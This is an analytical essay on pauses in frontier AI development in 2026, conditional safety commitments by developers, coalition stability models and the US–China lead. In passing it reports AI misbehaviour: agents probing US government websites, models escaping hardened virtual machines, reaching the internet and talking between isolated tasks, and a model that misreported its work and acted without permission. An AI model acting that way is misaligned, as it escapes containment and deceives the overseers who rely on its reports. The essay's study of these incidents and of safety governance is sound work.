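The oldest case is the best evidence that restraint can hurt a developer commercially. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first model partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei believes the delay had "real commercial consequences", but this is his own account, and nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers.

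OpenAI explained its first pause of 2026 in a notice published on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the notice appeared.

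A separate problem slowed the Astra model. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's definition of "critical" includes devising and executing new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, so the hold delayed the release by five weeks at most.

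The second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

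Three days into that pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI made the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, available by mid-November, and it now has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI therefore went about six weeks longer than planned without a new flagship model, and the one it released was better behaved.

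There is no public evidence that rivals gained customers from any of OpenAI's pauses. In early September, a few weeks after the first pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some of the people it turned away may have gone to competitors, but the reason would have been the shortage of computing power, not the pause.

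There is also no evidence that staff left because of a pause. Siddiqui mentions resignations at OpenAI, but they came before the company became more cautious.

Any loss of technical ground is harder to assess. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", but no one has published an estimate of how far rivals advanced relative to it. The summer is also a poor test of stopping alone, because OpenAI's closest competitor stopped at nearly the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Because both companies lost a few weeks, neither would have lost much ground to the other. OpenAI's September pause is a better test, since Anthropic announced no pause that month, but it lasted four weeks at most and nobody has measured its effect.

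These pauses were also incomplete. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs and soon let models execute code again in a limited way. Le Recul, a small French site, reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that the company released another model four days after the September pause began. A developer that keeps selling and releasing models while it suspends some of its training will lose far less than one that stops altogether.

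The developers may have had other reasons to pause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations: the companies wanted to keep competitors out, rein in their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of chips. The shortage is the most relevant here because a company that cannot serve all its customers can profitably use the research chips that a pause frees, so it loses less by pausing than a company with chips to spare. But a chip shortage would not explain why OpenAI cancelled a finished model that was more capable than the one it was selling.

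Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are not known to have published comparable notices. They may have paused quietly or not at all. They did not visibly overtake the two companies that paused, but a gap of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed. Companies also gain and lose ground for reasons unrelated to pausing. Siegler describes Google as having fallen behind again by August and suggests that internal politics and a lack of focus were partly to blame.

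Developers expect restraint to put them at a disadvantage. Altman accepted in September that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He had also told staff that he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals, which would make little sense if stopping alone had no downsides. The six-week training delay that Lotz reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) is too recent to have had a measurable effect. On present evidence, a developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks without visibly losing its position. Nobody has tried a pause of several months at today's pace of development, which is the kind that most worries critics.

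### How much the leader decides

Under the frontier rule, the leading developer's system is the main source of danger, so its safeguards matter most. The leader can also use its models for defence. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Amodei adds that a leading company can more easily get rivals to copy its safety practices.

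Most of these benefits don't require a company to be first, however. *The Checklist* refers to staying close to the frontier, and a developer six weeks behind can still study models nearly as good as the best ones. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence its rivals from behind, though less strongly. Only the leader can decide how the most capable system is built, and a short lead can be lost before that control matters much. That control would be decisive if recursive self-improvement allowed a small lead to grow until nobody else could catch up.

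Leading also has drawbacks for safety. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", since rivals respond to each advance. A careful company that tries to stay ahead may shorten the time available to everyone, including itself. A leader also has little control over misuse, since attackers can use a less guarded model.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, raises a different objection, that competition is valuable partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. If that is right, it would be dangerous for any one developer, however careful, to have decisive influence over the future.

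### Weighing the loss against the time gained

Whether restraint reduces the overall risk depends on how much more dangerous the outsider is than the coalition, and on how much restraint raises the outsider's chance of finishing first. In a hypothetical race under the frontier rule, a coalition working at full speed has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. Restraint would cut that risk to 6 per cent by giving the coalition's researchers more time, but would also make an outsider more likely to win. The table shows how high the outsider's chance of winning can rise before restraint does more harm than good.

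| Outsider's risk if it finishes first | Total risk without restraint | Restraint helps if the outsider's chance of finishing first stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 36% |
| 50% | 14% | 18% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 14% |

If the outsider's chance of finishing first is p and its risk is 20 per cent, the total risk with restraint is 6 × (1 − p) + 20 × p, which reaches 11 per cent when p is about 36 per cent. An outsider twice as dangerous as the unrestrained coalition could therefore become more than three times as likely to finish first, and restraint would still reduce the total risk. If the outsider is truly reckless, even a small increase in its chance of finishing first would cancel the benefit. If it is no more dangerous than the unrestrained coalition, restraint cannot raise the total risk in this way.

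The result depends just as much on how the coalition uses the extra time. If restraint cut the coalition's risk only to 9 per cent, the limit for the outsider with a 20 per cent risk would fall from 36 to 18 per cent. People can reasonably oppose a unilateral slowdown if they think extra time would achieve little or that most outsiders are reckless. But those who think leading developers differ only moderately in their care should accept a considerable loss of position in exchange for better safety research.

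The case against restraint is weaker if each developer adds its own risk to the total, because the outsider then adds risk even when it comes second. If overtaking the coalition led the outsider to take more risks, that would still make things worse, but the members' restraint would reduce the risk they add themselves, whoever was ahead.

### How a coalition can limit the loss

A careless developer outside an agreement may not keep up its speed, because an incident can force it to stop and do work it could have done earlier. This happened to OpenAI in the summer. Before the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring did not cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The extended monitoring now takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A developer that had built such controls in advance would also have needed computing power for them,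 but it might have avoided the pauses. Parrack estimates that OpenAI had lost weeks to months to setbacks by the autumn, which suggests that building controls early can save substantial time.

However, an incident slows a developer down only if somebody makes it stop. OpenAI had a published safety framework, staff who criticized it and much public attention. A developer outside the agreement that hid or ignored its accidents could continue at full speed until one was catastrophic.

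A coalition can also plan to end its restraint before an outsider overtakes it. This limits the loss to the part of the lead it chose to give up, but members need to know how advanced the outsider's models are. If a coalition appears to be six months ahead of a rival whose unreleased models are three months better than its public ones, the real lead is only three months. The coalition would have to end its restraint while it still appeared to be three months ahead, or earlier to allow time to get back to full speed.

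An easy exit makes an agreement less risky to join but harder to trust. Members who know that the others may resume research at any moment have a reason to keep their own ready to restart, or to continue it in secret. MIRI's proposed treaty instead makes leaving very hard. A country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it later raced to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent the sudden race that the team fears, but they also remove the easy exit that might persuade a cautious leader to sign.

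Finally, a reputation for safety may offset some of the disadvantages of restraint by attracting staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of some responsible practice. He also believes that the company's record vindicates its decisions to give up revenue and large parts of its lead. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and he gives no figures that would separate the effect of safety from those of pay, growth and good models. But the pool of sympathetic staff is clearly large, since Nolan counts more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who signed "Pacing the Frontier". If many of them would refuse to work for a reckless company, an outsider that took the lead could have trouble hiring the people it needed to stay ahead. MIRI fears instead that researchers will move to wherever they can still do frontier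 work. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show which effect is stronger.

Customers could also favor careful developers, since a company that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that cheats on half its tasks. Gray Swan designed its tracker partly to help businesses compare such risks. But nobody has yet shown that buyers choose a safer model over a more capable one, and Nolan describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a better product.

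## Commitments that bind only if rivals join

A developer that expects to lose customers by slowing down alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down that binds only if named rivals, or enough of them, do the same. Such a commitment can take three forms. With a starting condition, a company changes nothing until enough others have signed, then all begin together. With a lapse clause, the promise binds from the first day but ends if a rival stops complying. With a matching promise, the company does whatever its rivals do, whether that means taking more care or less.

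The choice between a starting condition and a lapse clause matters most while no company knows what the others will do. A company waiting for a starting condition to be met keeps developing at full speed, whereas a company with a lapse clause is already restricting its development and needs a reason to stop holding back.

### The clauses at three companies

Anthropic used to promise restraint largely regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place, though Anthropic could lower those safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without them. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense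 to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix then sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

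1. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
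3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

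None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people on both sides of this debate. The first would not apply because Anthropic would have no significant lead, and the second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Close races are likely in practice, since American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei himself (quoted by Lotz). For cases outside the appendix, the policy states only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing".

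The promises Anthropic still makes to act alone are mostly about practices. It will maintain or improve its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also sets public goals for security and alignment, but calls these "not hard commitments".

OpenAI promises to do more unilaterally, but its policy has an escape clause. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of any model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism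 of this clause when it appeared.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets fairly strict conditions for such an adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI meets these conditions, one careless rival can lead it to weaken its safeguards, but not to the rival's level. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way.

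Google DeepMind's reservation is the broadest of the three. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level only after an internal governance body has accepted the case for its safety. But the company adds that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, which, read literally, makes the whole document conditional.

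All three companies also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose clause about stopping had no exception for careless rivals. The companies have since added or kept such exceptions in their own policies.

### The offer to pause if others do

Of these companies, only Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. In June 2026, it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if developers had systems for checking whether others around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too.

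Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reads this as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products. That reading is a little generous, because "We expect that we would" is a prediction, and the systems it depends on do not exist yet. Anthropic also wants several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. It concedes that one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would accomplish much less and would mainly change who leads.

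The offer looked weaker by November, when Amodei rejected a pause in his second essay. The two positions are consistent if he meant an unverified or open-ended pause, but he did not repeat the June offer in that passage. He did make a different promise there, without mentioning rivals, that if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

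No court can force a country to stay in a treaty, so economists who study environmental treaties have long asked which conditional promises would hold. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, members choose the pollution cuts that are best for the group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

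One version has a strikingly simple answer. Suppose each unit of pollution avoided is worth the same to every country, and a country's costs rise with the square of its own cuts. If an outsider cuts one unit, each of k members cuts k units, because the members take one another's benefits into account. When a member leaves, it saves most of its costs, and the only penalty is that the remaining members each cut one unit less. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if

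(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0,

so no more than three countries cooperate, whether the world has five or two hundred. Barrett found that larger coalitions can be stable under other assumptions, but only where full cooperation gains little over each country acting for itself.

In a simple example, five identical developers each choose whether to slow down. A developer that slows down loses 5 points a month, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, which gives every developer, itself included, 2 points a month. A developer that slows down alone therefore loses 3 points overall. Three that slow down together gain 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 point each. None of the three has a reason to leave, because the other two would then lose a point each by continuing, so they would speed up again and the one that left would gain nothing.

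An agreement among four members can't last in the same way. If one leaves, the other three still gain by continuing, so the one that left gets 6 points a month without slowing down, instead of 3 as a member. The table shows what happens as restraint becomes more valuable.

| Benefit to each developer when one slows down | Stable coalition | Total gain if all five slow down | Total gain with the stable coalition |
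|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 75 | 30 |

When a safety agreement offers little gain, it is worthwhile only if all five developers take part, so all five do. When it offers a large gain, two developers will go ahead on their own, so the other three know they can stay out.

The outlook is less bleak for AI than for the climate. Three of five frontier developers could account for most of the danger, whereas three countries out of two hundred are a small group. Developers also differ from one another. One that valued its own restraint at 6 points would slow down alone, and a company that takes catastrophe unusually seriously may be in roughly that position. But a developer that leaves an AI agreement can also take the members' customers, which makes leaving more tempting than in Barrett's model.

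### What a minimum number of members changes

Many treaties take effect only when enough parties have ratified them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals.

Such a rule has a modest use and an ambitious one. The modest use is to protect whoever signs first. In the example with a benefit of 2, a minimum of three members means that no developer has to slow down alone and lose 3 points a month until others join. This needs no threats, because three developers want to cooperate once each is sure the others will.

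The most ambitious minimum requires all five developers to sign before the agreement takes effect, so any one of them can block it. A developer that signs gets 5 points a month, and one that refuses gets nothing, so all five should sign. But this works only if developers believe the minimum will hold. If one refuses, the other four would gain 3 points each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to lower the minimum. A developer that expects this will refuse and collect 8 points. A high minimum therefore enlarges the coalition only if the members can't easily change it.

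The rule also covers only the start of the slowdown. Once all five developers have slowed down, one can still gain by leaving, unless the agreement lapses when any of them leaves. A durable agreement therefore probably needs both a starting condition and a lapse clause.

A count of signatures would also be a poor trigger for an AI agreement. Under the frontier rule, three trailing developers could meet a minimum of three and hardly change the risk. A better condition would name the developers that matter or, like the Montreal Protocol, require signatories to account for a minimum share of some total, such as the computing power used to train frontier models.

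### Coordinated pausing

The most fully developed conditional scheme for AI dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability should stop the others too. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
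2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers receive a notice, and they also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer analyses the capability, contains the model and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The pause that Alaga and Schuett propose covers training and deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. They want pauses to be rare, but they leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger one and how similar another model must be to be included. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

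The third step gives developers more reason to look for danger. Thorough testing puts a developer at a market disadvantage if it pauses alone after finding a danger, but not if its rivals pause too. Much therefore depends on whether they do.

By default, nothing happens to a developer that ignores the notice. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the scheme would rely on goodwill, and they discuss four versions that go progressively further. In a purely voluntary version, public pressure is the only sanction. If the developers have signed an agreement, one that carries on could be liable for breaking it. If they all use the same auditor, that auditor can notify them and may discover who has kept working, but only among its own clients. If the law requires the pause, a regulator can impose fines. (Antitrust law is an obstacle to the versions that rest on agreements.)

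A developer that hasn't signed faces only public pressure in every version except the legal one. In a footnote, Alaga and Schuett suggest that this pressure could be significant if people knew that a model had dangerous capabilities and that several developers had stopped. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one that gets little public attention.

The scheme also has no clause saying when the commitment lapses. If the members need four months to make a model safe and an outsider two months behind them ignores the notice, the members have a strong reason to resume development early. A public notice may even help the outsider, which would learn from it that the capability is within reach.

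OpenAI's public pause after the Hugging Face attack came close to an unplanned trial of the first three steps. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But Anthropic's pause that summer followed incidents of its own, and the other leading developers are not known to have joined in. A voluntary notice may have some influence, but there is little evidence that it does.

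### Whether everyone waits for everyone else

One objection to conditional promises is that if every company waits for the others, none will act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Felstead thinks the 2023 open letter failed because no developer could be confident that the others would follow.

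Whether promises produce this deadlock depends on their conditions. If three developers each promise to slow down once two others have slowed down, all three will wait forever. If each instead promises to slow down on the day that two others have made the same promise, all three start when the third signs. The companies' current clauses are closer to the first kind, because they depend on what rivals have done or can show, and none sets a date or a number of signatures.

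The second part of the objection is that companies can always excuse themselves by pointing to an outsider who is behaving worse. A condition that covers "all competitors" gives the least careful one a veto. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many observers saw the February rewrite as a broken promise and poses their question: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Some of the anger was about what the old policy had meant. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Adding a condition after the fact damages trust more than stating it at the outset.

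Anthropic has made it somewhat harder to use rivals as an excuse. If it believes the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. These checks are internal, but they prevent executives from quietly using a careless rival as a reason to proceed.

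So far the companies have also done more alone than their clauses require. OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards. There is no public sign that the company used its lapse clause to avoid them. Anthropic delayed a training run in November without waiting for other companies, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and a company may be more likely to use its clause when restraint would delay it by a year.

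A better argument for conditional promises than companies' good behaviour so far is that a company that states its condition tells rivals, legislators and its own staff what would make it slow down. If the condition is later met, they can hold the company to its promise without having to argue the whole case for slowing down again. The promise also requires nothing of the company while rivals refuse, so a cautious board can approve it more easily than a promise to pause alone.

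Such a promise is easy to make, which is also a weakness, because a company that never intends to slow down can make it too. The promise is informative only if others can check whether its condition has been met. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead.

In the example with five developers, whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how quickly the others detect it. Suppose three of them agree to slow down for a year. A member that complies gains 12 points, while one that secretly races gains 4 points a month until the other two notice and speed up, so cheating is worthwhile if they take more than three months to notice. If all five belong, and the agreement lapses as soon as they discover a cheat, cheating is worthwhile only if detection takes more than seven and a half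 months, because each member has more to lose. Hidden progress causes the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, and embedded evaluators are one proposed way to detect it sooner.

A conditional commitment also needs a way to measure whether its condition has been met. In November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published its own scores over time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Without those details, a rival that wanted to accept the proposal would not know what it was agreeing to.

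A company can make its offer more credible by taking a small step alone and promising a larger one if rivals join. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period comes close to this. Amodei wants a law requiring a 60-day wait, but he has not said that Anthropic would wait that long without one if, for example, OpenAI and Google agreed to do the same. Such a promise would name the rivals and the length of the wait, and the three companies could test it within one generation of models.

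## Whether Western commitments matter while Chinese developers stay outside

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each make a promise conditional on the other two keeping theirs, and could soon find out whether they had. They could hardly do the same with DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have signed none of the joint documents described so far and answer to a different government. If Chinese developers don't slow down, a Western slowdown might delay dangerous systems by only a few months, or leave a Chinese company in the lead.

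### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but most other Chinese developers made their safety promises within China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to assess their models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and manage and fix security weaknesses.

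Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments and found the wording so similar, sometimes identical, that the Chinese text was probably modelled on the Seoul one. The Chinese text says more about securing data and infrastructure and has a clause on open-source models. But it omits the main element of the Seoul text, which is danger thresholds and the steps a company must take when a model crosses one. A company that signed only the Chinese text has therefore promised to test its models but not to stop if they prove too dangerous. Singer suggests that thresholds looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it would not overregulate AI.

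China's industry ministry guides the alliance, which gives the promises more weight than a purely private pledge would have. An earlier pledge that the alliance's working groups drafted in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The companies updated the commitments in July 2025, and five more signed. Under the new text, companies should assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release. The framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to those that companies promised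 in Seoul, but it is a template that no company has to adopt.

Outsiders have little evidence about whether the companies keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. It may be testing as carefully as any American company, but outsiders cannot tell. Several Western signatories, by contrast, have at least published frameworks that others can criticise.

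### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law already requires some things that Western companies do voluntarily. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is reasonably reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Zhang and colleagues compared the two countries.

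However, these rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They apply to services for the public, so they do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen. The official documents that mention weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control are non-binding guidance.

The Chinese government takes the danger seriously, at least officially. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later that year, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. It was concerned partly by how often the models helped people without expertise produce complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier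 developer to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a safety framework with thresholds, which would give China a binding version of the Seoul promise.

Chinese developers are therefore outside the Western coalition mainly on pace and on thresholds for stopping. They are closer to it on testing before release than the lists of signatories suggest.

### The size of the lead

In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication, that the leading American labs were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the United States had about seven times as much computing power as China. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months.

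Both figures describe a race in which the leaders keep advancing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a coalition should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a part built from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchased training environments. It focuses mostly on distillation because distillation may matter a great deal and American companies could do something about it.

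### Amodei and Sacks on the lead

Because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Wang estimates that lead at six to nine months, less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Amodei wants to make up the difference by enlarging the lead and talking to China. In his second essay, he calls for the United States to pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

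His company, Anthropic, thinks these two aims support each other. In a post describing two possible versions of 2028, it expects the best chance of engaging China on safety to come if America has kept its advantage in computing power. This could be right, since a country that is falling behind has more reason to want a truce. The view is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

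Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. The answers affect how long a coalition can wait. If a two-month Chinese lead would be harmless, the coalition can wait until China is slightly ahead, but if it would be decisive, the coalition should stop waiting well before its own lead runs out.

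David Sacks and others who oppose pacing argue that any slowing helps China, because the American lead is only months long and shrinks every month that American companies hold back. Wang similarly advises Americans to settle their fears about AI so that they can pull ahead.

This is mostly correct as a statement about relative position. An American company that slows down will usually lose some of its lead. But if Chinese companies depend on American models, the lead shrinks by less than the length of the slowdown. More importantly, a slowdown can help China and still make a catastrophe less likely. If the most dangerous systems of the next two years are American, careful work on them may be worth a few months of the lead. Sacks's conclusion follows only if losing part of the lead is worse than the accidents that the extra time could prevent.

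### The argument from computing power

Forethought, a research organisation, published a different answer by Parrack in October 2026. It considers a form of pacing that slows research but doesn't limit how widely companies deploy the models they have. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether it is compatible with American national security. Parrack concludes that it is, because the country's real advantage over China is its computing power, which is about nine times China's, and China would need years to close that gap.

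A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and 1.9 times the research speed. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

If China has 1 unit of total computing power and the United States has 9, and each spends 0.5 on research, China has 0.5 left to run AI models in its economy and armed forces. The United States has 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. With Wang's ratio of seven to one, it would have 13 times as much. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more of them, and Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar case with a ratio of ten to one, comparing AI systems to virtual employees whose number depends on the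 available chips.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. This matters because, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a single Chinese lab with enough chips could match the American leaders, whatever the national totals. If the Chinese lab in Parrack's comparison holds 29 per cent of the country's AI computing power, giving it all the rest would make it equal to one leading American lab and eliminate the American advantage in research speed. But China would then have no computing power left for deployment, so the American advantage there would grow. CSIS also expects pooling to help less over time, because training a frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

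Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Suppose China tripled its computing power and America's stayed the same. The lab-to-lab advantage would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2, which by the same square-root rule would make American research only 8 per cent faster than China's. The United States would have 5 times as much computing power left for deployment as China, instead of 17 times. It would still be ahead but could no longer count on catching up quickly after a pause. The future of the controls is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a middle path as more likely than either bargaining over them with China or enforcing them strictly.

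The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The figure of 1.9 holds only if both sides have equally capable models, because better models speed up research. In Gan's models, research becomes ten times faster between automated coding and top-expert-dominating AI. A Chinese lab ahead by about 28 per cent of that distance would do research 1.9 times as productively with the same chips, which would cancel the American advantage. A leading lab at full speed needs nearly a year to gain that much ground at the beginning of the period, but little more than a month at the end. Parrack's argument is therefore much safer to apply to pacing now than to pacing in the last months before AI surpasses human experts, when a small miscalculation could have permanent effects.

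### A slowdown as the way to a deal

The AI Futures Project thinks safety needs far more time than any lead could provide, so Lifland concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Slowing down at home would then be valuable mostly because it helps bring about such an agreement.

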